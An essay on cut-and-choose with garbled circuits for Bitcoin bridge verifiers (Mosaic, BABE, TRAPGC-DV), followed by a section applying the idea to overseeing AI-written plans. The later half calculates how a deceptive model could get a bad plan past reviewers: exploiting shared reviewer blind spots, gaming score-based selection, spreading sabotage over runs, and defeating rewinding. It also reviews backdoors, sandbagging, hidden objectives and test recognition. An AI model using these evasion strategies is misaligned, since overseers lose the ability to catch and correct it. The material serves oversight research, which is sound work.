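Using cut-and-choose on Bitcoin creates two problems. The copies have different labels, so the prover would have to post a separate set for every copy the challenger kept, and Bitcoin charges for each byte. The copies also can't all output the same secret, because the challenger would learn it from the opened ones. Lindell's 2013 protocol avoided a similar leak by delaying the inspection, but that doesn't work for a bridge because the inspection has to come before the deposit.

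*Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems by linking the labels of all copies, a technique it credits to Liam Eagen's 2025 design Glock. The prover draws two random polynomials for each input wire, one for the value 0 and one for 1. The label for a value in copy i comes from evaluating that value's polynomial at i. If the challenger will open t copies, the polynomials have degree t, so determining one takes t + 1 points.

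Suppose the prover builds five copies and the challenger opens two. The polynomial for the value 1 on some wire is f(x) = x² + x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 13:

| Copy | What happens to it | f at this copy | How the challenger learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | 4 | the prover posts it on Bitcoin |
| 2 | opened | 8 | inspection |
| 3 | kept | 1 | calculates it from the other three |
| 4 | kept | 9 | calculates it from the other three |
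| 5 | opened | 6 | inspection |

After the inspection, the challenger has two points on f, and every value from 0 to 12 is still possible for copy 1. When the prover later enters a 1 on this wire, it posts the value for copy 1. The challenger then has three points, enough to find f and calculate the labels for copies 3 and 4. It still has only two points on the polynomial for the value 0, so it can't run any copy on a different input. Huang, Katz and Evans used the same kind of threshold in 2013 to combine the output labels of opened and evaluated circuits.

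In the design note *Efficient verifiable cut and choose for Glock*, the prover first publishes commitments to the coefficients of every polynomial and to its value for every copy. The challenger checks that these commitments are consistent, which prevents the prover from using labels that don't lie on the polynomial. During the inspection, the challenger also confirms that each opened circuit uses the labels the polynomials give.

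To make the prover reveal the missing value, the parties use adaptor signatures. The challenger prepares two incomplete signatures for each input wire, one for each value of the bit. The prover needs a complete signature for every wire before it can post its transaction, and completes one by adding the missing value:

complete signature = incomplete signature + f(i).

Anyone can read the complete signature on the chain. The challenger subtracts the incomplete one, which it made itself, and obtains f(i).

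The output works similarly. In each copy, the label that means "proof invalid" is a point on another polynomial, g, and the secret is g(0). Opening t copies gives the challenger t points on g. If the proof is invalid, a single correct unopened copy gives the challenger one more point, which is enough to calculate g(0). The secret is a private signing key, so the challenger can claim the deposit with an ordinary Bitcoin signature.

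The prover therefore posts one signature per input wire, no matter how many copies the challenger kept. It can post fewer by treating each byte as one wire with 256 possible values. A 128-byte input then needs 128 signatures instead of 1,024, but 32,768 polynomials instead of 2,048. The additional polynomials stay off the chain, so they require more computation and storage but add no fees.

The method is weak at the step where it saves the most. A Lamport signature reveals the labels by definition, but Bitcoin can't tell whether a signature came from completing an adaptor. Tiwari and Feickert, two of Mosaic's developers, write in *Antichain Winternitz* (2026) that with adaptors nothing guarantees that the transaction reveals the labels. The design note already describes one such case, where the challenger signs the transaction by itself. The challenger then has no labels, so it can't run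 the circuits, and the prover can punish it after a delay.

Tiwari and Feickert replace the adaptors with chains of hashes. Bitcoin accepts the prover's transaction only if it contains a valid codeword, which anyone can turn into labels using a public table that the parties check during setup. This takes up to 52.9% less space on the blockchain than Lamport signatures, but requires storing 43.8 kilobytes of data per bit of the message.

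### How many copies, and how large

The degree of the polynomials equals the number of opened copies, so the parties have to fix that number in advance and can't toss a coin to decide whether to open each copy. To keep 1/C(n, e) at or below 2^-40, they can build 181 copies and leave seven unopened, which makes the degree 174.

Garg and colleagues measured the existing Groth16 circuit and give its size as 42 GiB, or 40.5 GiB in their detailed comparison. It has 2.7 billion gates that are not free, and each takes only 16 bytes because nobody's input has to stay private. Garbling the circuit takes 353.7 seconds on one processor core. The table shows these figures multiplied by the numbers of copies that meet the 2^-40 target, along with the same calculation for BABE's own circuit, which is 22.2 MiB and takes 0.175 seconds to garble.

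| Built | Kept | Groth16 circuit: garbling | Groth16 circuit: storage | BABE: garbling | BABE: storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 10 | 7.7 hours | 405 GiB | 14 seconds | 222 MiB |
| 181 | 7 | 17.8 hours | 284 GiB | 32 seconds | 155 MiB |
| 2,268 | 4 | 9.3 days | 162 GiB | 6.6 minutes | 89 MiB |
| 18,756 | 3 | 77 days | 122 GiB | 55 minutes | 67 MiB |

The garbling times are for one core, and using more cores shortens them. Garg and colleagues used all the cores of a laptop processor to complete BABE's setup for 181 copies in nine seconds. That time includes both parties' work but not network delay.

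For the Groth16 circuit, they chose building 181 copies and keeping seven as their main setting because the garbling doesn't take too long and the labels for seven copies still fit on the chain at an acceptable cost. Linked labels remove the concern about on-chain cost, so the parties could instead build 78 copies and keep ten. This cuts the garbling by more than half but requires 43% more storage. Alpen Labs' *Introducing Mosaic* (2026) explains that more copies add to the prover's off-chain work but take up no extra block space.

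### Smaller circuits

One arrangement between two parties requires hundreds of gigabytes, so most recent work tries to shrink the circuit. One approach uses designated-verifier proofs, which only the holder of a particular secret can check. Knowing the secret makes the check much simpler. Glock combined such a proof with a different type of elliptic curve and, according to Garg and colleagues, reduced the garbled circuit to 12 megabytes. They add that nobody currently pursues this version in practice because many cryptographers don't trust the security of that type of curve. Mosaic uses a circuit for Groth16.

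*TRAPGC-DV* (Futoransky, Barbàra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard Groth16 proof and wraps it in a second, designated-verifier proof. The challenger generates the parameters for the second proof from a secret seed and reveals the seed after the prover has committed to its proof. The circuit then only has to do three multiplications of fixed curve points by numbers. The protocol still relies on cut-and-choose to ensure that the prover garbled this smaller circuit correctly.

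BABE changes what the circuit is for. A Groth16 proof has three parts, π₁, π₂ and π₃, and is valid if

e(π₁, π₂) + e(π₃, x₁) = x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ depend on the claim, and e is a pairing, a kind of multiplication for points on elliptic curves. Pairings account for most of the 42 GiB. BABE avoids garbling them by using witness encryption, which locks a message so that only somebody with a valid proof can read it.

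The challenger draws a random number r and gives the prover r·x₁ and r·x₂ + m, where m is a secret message. A prover with a valid proof and the value r·π₁ can compute

e(r·π₁, π₂) + e(π₃, r·x₁) = r·x₂

and subtract the result to obtain m. But π₁ doesn't exist yet when the parties set up the protocol, and the prover must not learn r, since it could then find m without a proof. The garbled circuit therefore has a single task, to multiply π₁ by the hidden r.

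This reverses the roles. The challenger garbles the circuits, and the prover inspects and evaluates them. To withdraw, the prover posts π₁ and the challenger answers with the labels. If the challenger doesn't answer in time, the prover wins. Otherwise the prover evaluates the circuit, decrypts m and posts it to release the bitcoin. Bad circuits could now stop an honest prover from withdrawing with a valid proof, but one correct copy among those it kept is enough to prevent this.

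The multiplication circuit builds on a method from *Argo MAC* (Eagen and Lai, 2026). Multiplying a curve point takes millions of gates in a binary circuit but only one in Argo's arithmetic circuits (Bitcoin Optech, 2026).

BABE costs $37.82 on the chain, almost the same as the Groth16 circuit, but this figure assumes that both parties are honest during setup. In the basic protocol with cut-and-choose, the challenger posts labels for every copy that the prover kept. *Non-Interactive Translation of Winternitz Signatures to Lamport Signatures via Secret Sharing* (Sergeevitch, Staniec and colleagues, 2026) reduces BABE's scripts to less than a third of their size, small enough for Bitcoin's standard limits. Alpen Labs claims that another new technique makes circuits such as BABE's and Argo's 20 to 45 times smaller.

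If circuits keep shrinking, proofs of correct garbling may become practical and make cut-and-choose unnecessary. The 45 million gates that Alpen Labs' program can handle include about 616,000 AND gates, which take up about 10 megabytes at 16 bytes each. That is close to the size of Glock's small circuit but still much smaller than the circuit for Groth16.

### What is running

The papers on BitVM3, Mosaic, BABE and TRAPGC-DV are all preprints, and their security arguments differ in strength. Alpen Labs announced in May 2026 that Mosaic came with a complete security analysis and production-grade code. The preprint's abstract, revised in July, says only that the paper "sketch[es] why Mosaic is secure". Woll and colleagues give a general proof for designs of this type, under stated assumptions about the garbling.

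Mosaic has been running on a public test network since July 29, 2026. In *Alpen Enters Partner Integration Phase with Testnet III* (2026), Alpen Labs claims that Mosaic is the first garbled-circuit verifier for Bitcoin open to the public. The network uses test coins, so nobody can lose real bitcoin if the verifier fails. The company had not yet launched its main network.

Babylon Labs, where a BABE co-author works, is building vaults that let people borrow against bitcoin without moving it off the Bitcoin chain. The Turkish report *A16z Crypto, Babylon'un Bitcoin teminat altyapısına 15 milyon dolar yatırdı* describes the vaults as based on witness encryption and garbled circuits. In May 2026, the company announced that it would launch a public test network at the end of that month, according to COINTURK's *Babylon yeni Trustless Bitcoin Vault testnet’inin Mayıs sonunda devreye alınacağını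 açıkladı*.

On October 14, Babylon proposed connecting the vaults to Aave, a large lending service. The plan still faced two votes when 채 (2026) reported on it in *바빌론, 래핑 없이 네이티브 BTC로 에이브 V4 대출 추진*. The report also describes a dispute over emergency powers that could block withdrawals, a risk that inspecting garbled circuits cannot remove. In December, one of Babylon's founders proposed ending the company's older staking programme and moving its engineers to the vaults (EconoTimes, *Babylon’s Active Bitcoin (BTC) Stake Falls to 5,401*, 2026).

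BitVM2 remains further along in deployment than the garbled-circuit designs. Garg and colleagues count several live and test networks that use it. GOAT Network launched a BitVM2 test network in January 2026 but had only plans for garbled-circuit disputes.

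## Spot-checking plans written by an AI system: which guarantees carry over

Cut-and-choose protects the checker even from a constructor with unlimited computing power, which is a reason to consider it for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The AI system would be the constructor, writing plans, and a reviewer would be the checker. But the reviewer can't rebuild a plan from a seed and compare the two, and may be unable to tell whether carrying out a plan would do harm even after reading every word of it.

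### Many plans and too few reviewers

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes dividing an AI agent's work among separate systems. Generative models write many different plans for a task that people set. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help select one, and the rest go unused. Further systems carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Each plan must be in a form that the next system can act on. Drexler adds that humans may also be able to read the plans, with caveats, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

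One capable model could fill every role in this arrangement, so the writers and critics might collude. Drexler argued in an online discussion that defectors already make large human conspiracies difficult, and that deliberate differences between AI systems can almost guarantee that they won't cooperate against people.

Carefully reviewing every plan may take too much work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme against their overseers, warns that review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output. Checking a random sample takes less work but can easily miss rare bad actions. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith calculates that if overseers checked one action in a thousand, a system that needed only five bad actions would have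 a 99.5% chance of going undetected.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is true or an action is right, and a simulated human judge decides. Every answer and action goes through a debate, not just a sample of them, and a finished research paper must pass n debates. The sketch instead reduces the checking within each debate, which follows a single branch of the argument chosen by the debaters, so most of the possible arguments stay unexamined.

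None of these works mentions garbled circuits, and no published source appears to make the comparison. The calculations below are original, except for figures credited to a source.

### What carries over

Suppose a team asks a model for 100 plans for the same task. The team stores the plans where the model can't change them, then randomly draws the ones a reviewer will read. The model must choose which plans to spoil before the draw, just as a constructor does. A random draw works even if several models write the plans and agree on where to hide the bad ones, whereas Drexler relies on diversity to prevent collusion. Being able to recognise tests doesn't help a model either, because no plan has been selected for review when the model writes it.

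The model must not be able to alter the stored plans, or to influence or predict which ones are drawn for checking. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that AI systems may write some of the code for the monitors and logs later used to oversee them. A model that helped write the random number generator might be able to predict its output.

An overseer can also rewind the model, because it controls the machine on which the model runs. The checker of a garbled circuit can't do this to the constructor. Lindell and Pinkas's simulator rewound the constructor, but only in a proof. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them.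 This guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes in storage that the overseer doesn't restore.

The other requirements of cut-and-choose are harder to meet:

| Requirement | Garbled circuits | Written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copies fixed before the draw | Hashes and commitments | Stored files, or a saved model state |
| Unpredictable draw | Joint coin toss | Random numbers the model can't influence |
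| Conclusive check | Rebuild the circuit and compare | A reviewer's judgement |
| Interchangeable copies | All compute the same function | Plans differ in method and quality |
| Protection from other unopened copies | A vote, or one correct copy | None, because the team carries out one plan |

### Why the error falls only as 1/N

Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every bad plan. The model writes N plans, the reviewer reads all but one chosen at random, and the team carries out the unread plan if the others are all good. If two or more plans are bad, the reviewer is certain to read at least one of them. The model's best chance of getting a bad plan carried out is therefore to write exactly one, which the team will carry out with probability 1/N.

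If the model hides one bad plan among 100, the chance that the team carries out that plan is 1%. With 40 plans, the chance is 1 in 40, whereas a constructor who cheats on 40 garbled circuits under Lindell's protocol has about a 1 in a trillion (2^-40) chance of success. The constructor has to guess the coin toss for every circuit, but the model has to guess only which plan the team will carry out. No other plan can outvote or correct that one, so reaching 2^-40 would take about a trillion plans.

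One commenter on Drexler's post suggested asking 10 to 20 other models for a plan and checking that none differs significantly, reasoning that rational agents should agree. This would restore a kind of vote, but two sound plans for building a factory may have little in common. Disagreement between plans is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than disagreement between garbled circuits, which proves that somebody cheated.

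Reading all the other plans is also more work than necessary. Suppose the reviewer reads a random 50 of the 100, and the team picks one of the remaining 50 at random. A single bad plan succeeds with probability 1/100, because the team is equally likely to pick any of the 100. Two bad plans succeed only if the team picks one of them and the other is among the 49 plans that stay unread, which has probability 2/100 × 49/99, or 0.99%. With three or more bad plans, the chance of success is lower still. If the reviewer is perfect, reading the other 49 plans as well would not lower the maximum chance of success below 1/100.

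The model's 1% chance of success applies to a single attempt. If the team shuts the model down after finding a bad plan, the model cannot try again. If the team instead asks for another 100 plans each time, a model that keeps trying has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts.

### A reviewer who misses flaws

Now suppose that the reviewer recognises a bad plan with probability τ, independently each time, much as a gate test in MiniLEGO exposes a bad gate only some of the time. The reviewer again reads all but one of the N plans. If b of them are bad, the team is about to carry out a bad one with probability b/N. The reviewer must then miss the other b − 1, so the model succeeds with probability

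b(1 − τ)^(b−1) / N.

For 100 plans, this gives:

| Bad plans | Success if τ = 0.5 | Success if τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 3.28% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.87% |
| 20 | less than 0.0001% | 2.70% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.29% |

A reviewer who catches half of the bad plans does as well as a perfect one, because adding a second bad plan doubles the chance that the team picks a bad one but leaves the other for the reviewer, who has a 50% chance of catching it. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the bad plans (τ = 0.1), the model does best by writing nine or ten of them, which nearly quadruples its chance of success. The team would then need 388 plans instead of 100 to bring that chance back to 1%.

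A fallible reviewer will also reject some good plans. An honest constructor's garbled circuits always pass when the checker rebuilds them, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of good plans would reject at least one in 63% of honest batches if each review covered 99 plans. A team that stopped at every rejection would therefore abandon most honest batches. Continuing after a single rejection would avoid many of those stops, but it would also let a dishonest model include more bad plans at the same risk of being stopped.

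Reading a plan doesn't spoil it, as opening a garbled circuit does, so a team may do better to review the plan it intends to carry out. If each review has a τ = 0.1 chance of catching a flaw, and the reviewer's misses really are independent, 99 reviews of that plan would all miss a flaw with probability 0.9^99, or about 1 in 34,000. Spreading the same 99 reviews over the other plans leaves the model a 1 in 26 chance of getting a flawed plan through undetected. Random opening makes more sense when a test destroys what it tests, as a crash test does, or when the team will carry out far more plans than anyone can read.

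### A flaw that every plan shares

These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. Two reviewers might each catch half of all bad plans in tests where faulty budgets and faulty chemistry are equally common. The first misses flaws at random, while the second always notices faulty budgets and never notices faulty chemistry. A model that puts a chemical flaw in all 100 plans gets past the second reviewer every time. Even a model that doesn't know this weakness, and tosses a coin to choose one kind of flaw for all 100 plans, succeeds half the time, compared with at most 1% against the first reviewer.

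For a flaw that the reviewer can't see, τ is zero and the formula gives b/N. The model can then spoil every plan and be certain to succeed, and neither more plans nor more reading will help. Against a model that chooses its flaws, τ must therefore be the reviewer's accuracy on the flaw it is worst at noticing, among those the model can find, rather than its average accuracy.

Cut-and-choose on garbled circuits has no such weakness, but only because opening a copy is conclusive.

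The n debates in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues must also be independent. Repeating a debate helps if the judges err at random, but an argument that exploits a bias all the judges share can win every time. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry about systematic ones. They count reliable human judgement among the hardest parts of their argument to secure. They also describe obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with its available computing power.

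Plans can share a flaw without any intent to deceive, particularly if one model wrote them all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "informed oversight", in which the overseer knows everything the AI system knew when it produced an output and always judges the output correctly on that basis. This would rule out misaligned behaviour, but it would not prevent harm that the system didn't foresee. The paper's example is a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. If a hundred plans all used this compound, the overseer could review every one and still miss the danger.

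### Choosing the plan that looks best

People generate many plans so they can use the best one, but choosing by quality lets the model influence which plan goes unread. Suppose an automated test scores 100 plans, the team carries out the highest-scoring plan, and the reviewer reads the other 99. A model that can predict the scores can make its one bad plan score highest. The reviewer then never reads that plan, and the chance that the team carries it out rises from 1% under random selection to nearly 100%.

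Reviewing a random sample of the plans doesn't fix this by itself. If the reviewer reads a random half and the team carries out the highest-scoring plan in the other half, the attractive bad plan has a 50% chance of going unread and, because it scores highest, being carried out.

The critics Drexler proposes would also assess the winning plan. The outcome then depends on their accuracy and no longer on the number of plans. An attractive bad plan succeeds if the critics miss it, which happens with probability 1 − τ. If the team discards the bad plans it finds and keeps the rest, the model can gain by writing more bad plans. With τ = 0.5 and ten bad plans at the top of the ranking, at least one survives with probability 99.9%, and the team then carries it out.

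A team could keep the 1/N bound by setting a minimum score in advance, requiring at least N plans to reach it, and choosing among those at random. For every bad plan, the model would then have to write N − 1 good ones that reach that score. The team would get an average passing plan instead of the best one, a trade-off that a checker of garbled circuits doesn't face.

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their argument to more dangerous settings by debating candidate actions before the agent takes them. They suggest keeping the error rate among candidates at some ε and reducing the harm further by generating many candidates. Whether more candidates help depends on how the agent chooses among them. A random choice is bad with probability ε however many candidates there are, and choosing the highest-rated one can favour errors the debate failed to catch.

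### When full disclosure reveals nothing

A result about machine learning shows that a defect can stay hidden even after full disclosure of a model's data, its calculations and the random numbers it used. Demanding this information, which is what a constructor discloses when it opens a garbled circuit, may therefore not make a team's reviews conclusive.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the classifier on a random sample of applications, but the sample is unlikely to include one that triggers the backdoor. If one application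 in a billion triggered it, a million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of including such an application.

One of their constructions works for any classifier. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes to the data, and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone without the signing key can't feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This result covers tests that only run the classifier. A client who could read its code might notice the signature check.

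A second construction remains hidden even then. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a training method that computes a set of randomly chosen functions of the input and learns how to combine them. The company uses the agreed data, follows the agreed method exactly and tampers only with the random choices. It can then give the client the classifier, the training data and the random numbers. A client that repeats the training will get an identical classifier. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell that the random numbers contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple kind of neural network, based on a different assumption.

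The client's test is the same as the one in cut-and-choose, but the defective classifier passes it. With garbled circuits, every seed produces a circuit for the agreed function, so a circuit that matches the one rebuilt from its seed is correct. In training, some random numbers produce a sound classifier and others produce a compromised one. Repeating the training therefore shows that the company followed the procedure, but not that the classifier is sound.

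If the random numbers are the problem, someone other than the company should choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could toss coins for them, much as Lindell and Pinkas's parties do to choose the check copies. The company would then have to prove that it used those numbers. But this helps only if the client has hired the company for its computing power. It is much harder to apply if the company also contributes its expertise, and people ask an AI system for a plan because of its expertise.

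The client can also try two ways of disabling a backdoor without finding it. It can train the classifier a little further, but the backdoors based on signatures can survive this. It can also add random noise to each input, but this works only if the client knows roughly how large the triggering changes are.

These theorems are about classifiers, and the strongest cover only particular training methods, so they don't prove that a written plan can hide an undetectable defect. They still apply to a plan that tells the team to install a classifier with such a defect, because reading the plan can't reveal more than inspecting the classifier would.

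### Making plans easier to check

One reply is to ask for narrower plans. Drexler gives the everyday example of travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations. A program can check that an itinerary uses real flights, arrives on time and stays within budget, and a traveller may not care which of several such itineraries they get. The check is then nearly conclusive, and the plans are nearly interchangeable. But narrow tasks can still add up to a harmful whole. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating each step might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

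A larger plan may rest on many small judgements that a reviewer can check separately. Guan and colleagues study computations that consult an "oracle", a source of answers that nobody can see inside, such as a human judge. They call a computation ε-robust if altering up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't change the result.

The method requires the model to commit to all its answers and prove that they lead to the claimed result. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so each random check finds a wrong one with probability greater than ε. For ε = 10%, the probability that 264 random checks all miss the wrong answers is below 2^-40, however large the computation. This probability falls exponentially with the number of checks, as it does for garbled circuits, because a small group of wrong answers cannot make the result wrong.

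Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier that stood in for the judge. For an error of 2^-40, the verifier called the classifier about 76 times. On the largest computation, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation in full, not counting a preparation step that it performs once per computation.

A conclusion drawn from the average of ten thousand documents may be robust in this sense, but a plan that one line of code can make dangerous is not, and a cheating model would tend to write that kind of plan. The protocol also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If the oracle is a human judge with a blind spot, the proof shows what the judge would have said, including any mistakes the judge would have made.

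With a proof for the whole plan, the team could check the one plan it wants to use and would not need random opening. But someone must first write down precisely what the plan has to achieve, and the proof covers only that. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which introduced the robust setting that Guan and colleagues use, also cites a theorem that not all computations that consult an oracle can have efficient proofs. The paper constructs such proofs for robust computations and for oracles with a particular algebraic structure.

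The remaining reply is to accept the 1/N error and use the method only where one bad plan can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of such a setting from Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Low stakes alignment*. If no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ, and developers can retrain the system within k decisions, the aim is to keep its total loss over T decisions no more than about ρk√T above that of a system that always acts as intended. The average excess loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. The target is of little use if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is close to everything at stake.

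To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues place their research agent in an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They assume the agent would need some minimum number of bad actions to sabotage the research. If so, even random checks can be effective. Suppose a reviewer checks a tenth of all actions, chosen independently at random, and recognises half of the bad ones. Each bad action then has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. An agent that needs five bad actions has a 77% chance of going undetected, but one that needs 100 has a 0.6% chance.

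The agent could get around this by spreading the sabotage over many runs. Buhl and colleagues therefore require each run to be isolated from the others, but concede that the resets may not ensure this. The agent might interfere with the resets, or its copies might coordinate without communicating, because they are all based on the same underlying system.

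## Experiments on random checks of AI work

In a recent study, AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of faulty AI-written code changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three of Anthropic's Claude models the same 90 code changes (patches) for the web framework Django. Coding agents had written the patches to fix reported problems, and all of them passed the usual tests. Stricter tests, which the researchers then corrected by hand, showed that 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

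The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
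| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 of 55 (64%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

At high effort, Opus had a detection rate τ of 0.55. Its false alarms would cause more trouble, because at a rate of 2 in 35, more than 99% of honest batches of 99 plans would contain at least one wrongly rejected plan.

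A second review by the same model may add very little. Opus reviewed 20 patches twice at high effort and never changed its verdict, although a sample that small can't rule out changes in up to 16% of cases. Different models can also miss the same errors. The researchers later added three patches that a software bug had excluded, one correct and two incorrect. All three models accepted both incorrect patches at every effort setting, which makes 18 misses in 18 reviews. If the misses had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 15,000.

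Even the correct verdicts were open to dispute. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the data. An AI model then judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failed test checked for something the original problem report did not require. The reviewers may therefore have been reasonable to accept some of the patches they appeared to miss. Checking an opened garbled circuit does not raise this kind of dispute.

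### Which flaws reviewers miss

An average detection rate can hide a weakness that a cheating system would exploit. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used AI models to plant 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ran 12 AI reviewers on the altered papers and on clean copies. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each of four reviewers found in the astrophysics papers.

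| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

A system with advance knowledge that GPT-5.5 would review its work could lower the detection rate from 80% to 18% by misquoting a source instead of changing a number. Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, does better on citations because it has to retrieve and read the cited papers. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of all errors and did not trail Skepthical on citations in this way, perhaps because the models have better knowledge of that literature. Most of the 12 reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%.

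Errors that undermine a paper's main claim can be hard to find too. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted such errors in machine-learning papers and let each model name up to ten suspicious passages. The best model, GPT 5, named the right passage in 39.1% of 713 cases, and in 19.2% when limited to three guesses. Newer models would probably do better.

Sometimes the reviewer can't find the fault because the work doesn't contain the information needed to recognise it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each with five functions and one planted bug per function. One bug made an aircraft due for maintenance only when it had passed its limits on both flight hours and flight cycles, although passing either limit should be enough. The code runs without errors, and only someone who knows the aviation rule can see that it is wrong. Detection ranged from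 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether the reviewer could infer the rule from the code.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pools the findings of repeated, independent AI readings of scientific code. It reports that extra readings find more errors, but with diminishing returns, and that they also add false positives.

Much less is known about how well people do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code that contained planted bugs, but they could see from failing tests that something was wrong, so the study measured how they repaired faults, not whether they would have noticed them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested human judges in two studies,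 concludes that it is hard to help people check an AI system they know is usually right.

People may also skip the evidence that would show whether the work is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI found a serious error.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

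Some researchers have tested whether auditors can find a fault in an AI model itself. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and others, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its work was scored.

Bricken and others later made this exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a wider range of models. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

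The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal values are the closest equivalent to opening an item in cut-and-choose, but they did worse than the best prompting tools.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired its objective can't know which success rate applies.

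Every model in that test was hiding something, so the test could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the others odd but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

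The team classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. The exercise involved a single team and few models, so it can't give a reliable error rate.

Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

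### When the system can recognise a check

Once a model has handed in a set of plans, recognising a later check can't help it, because it can no longer change them. But an overseer who watches a model work sees only how it behaves during the test, so a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and others reported in 2025 that the best of nine leading models reached 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts, and 0.95 on those in which an AI system carried out a task in several steps.

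Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the measurement with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest. Every model they compared was also biased in rating conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the scores partly measure writing style.

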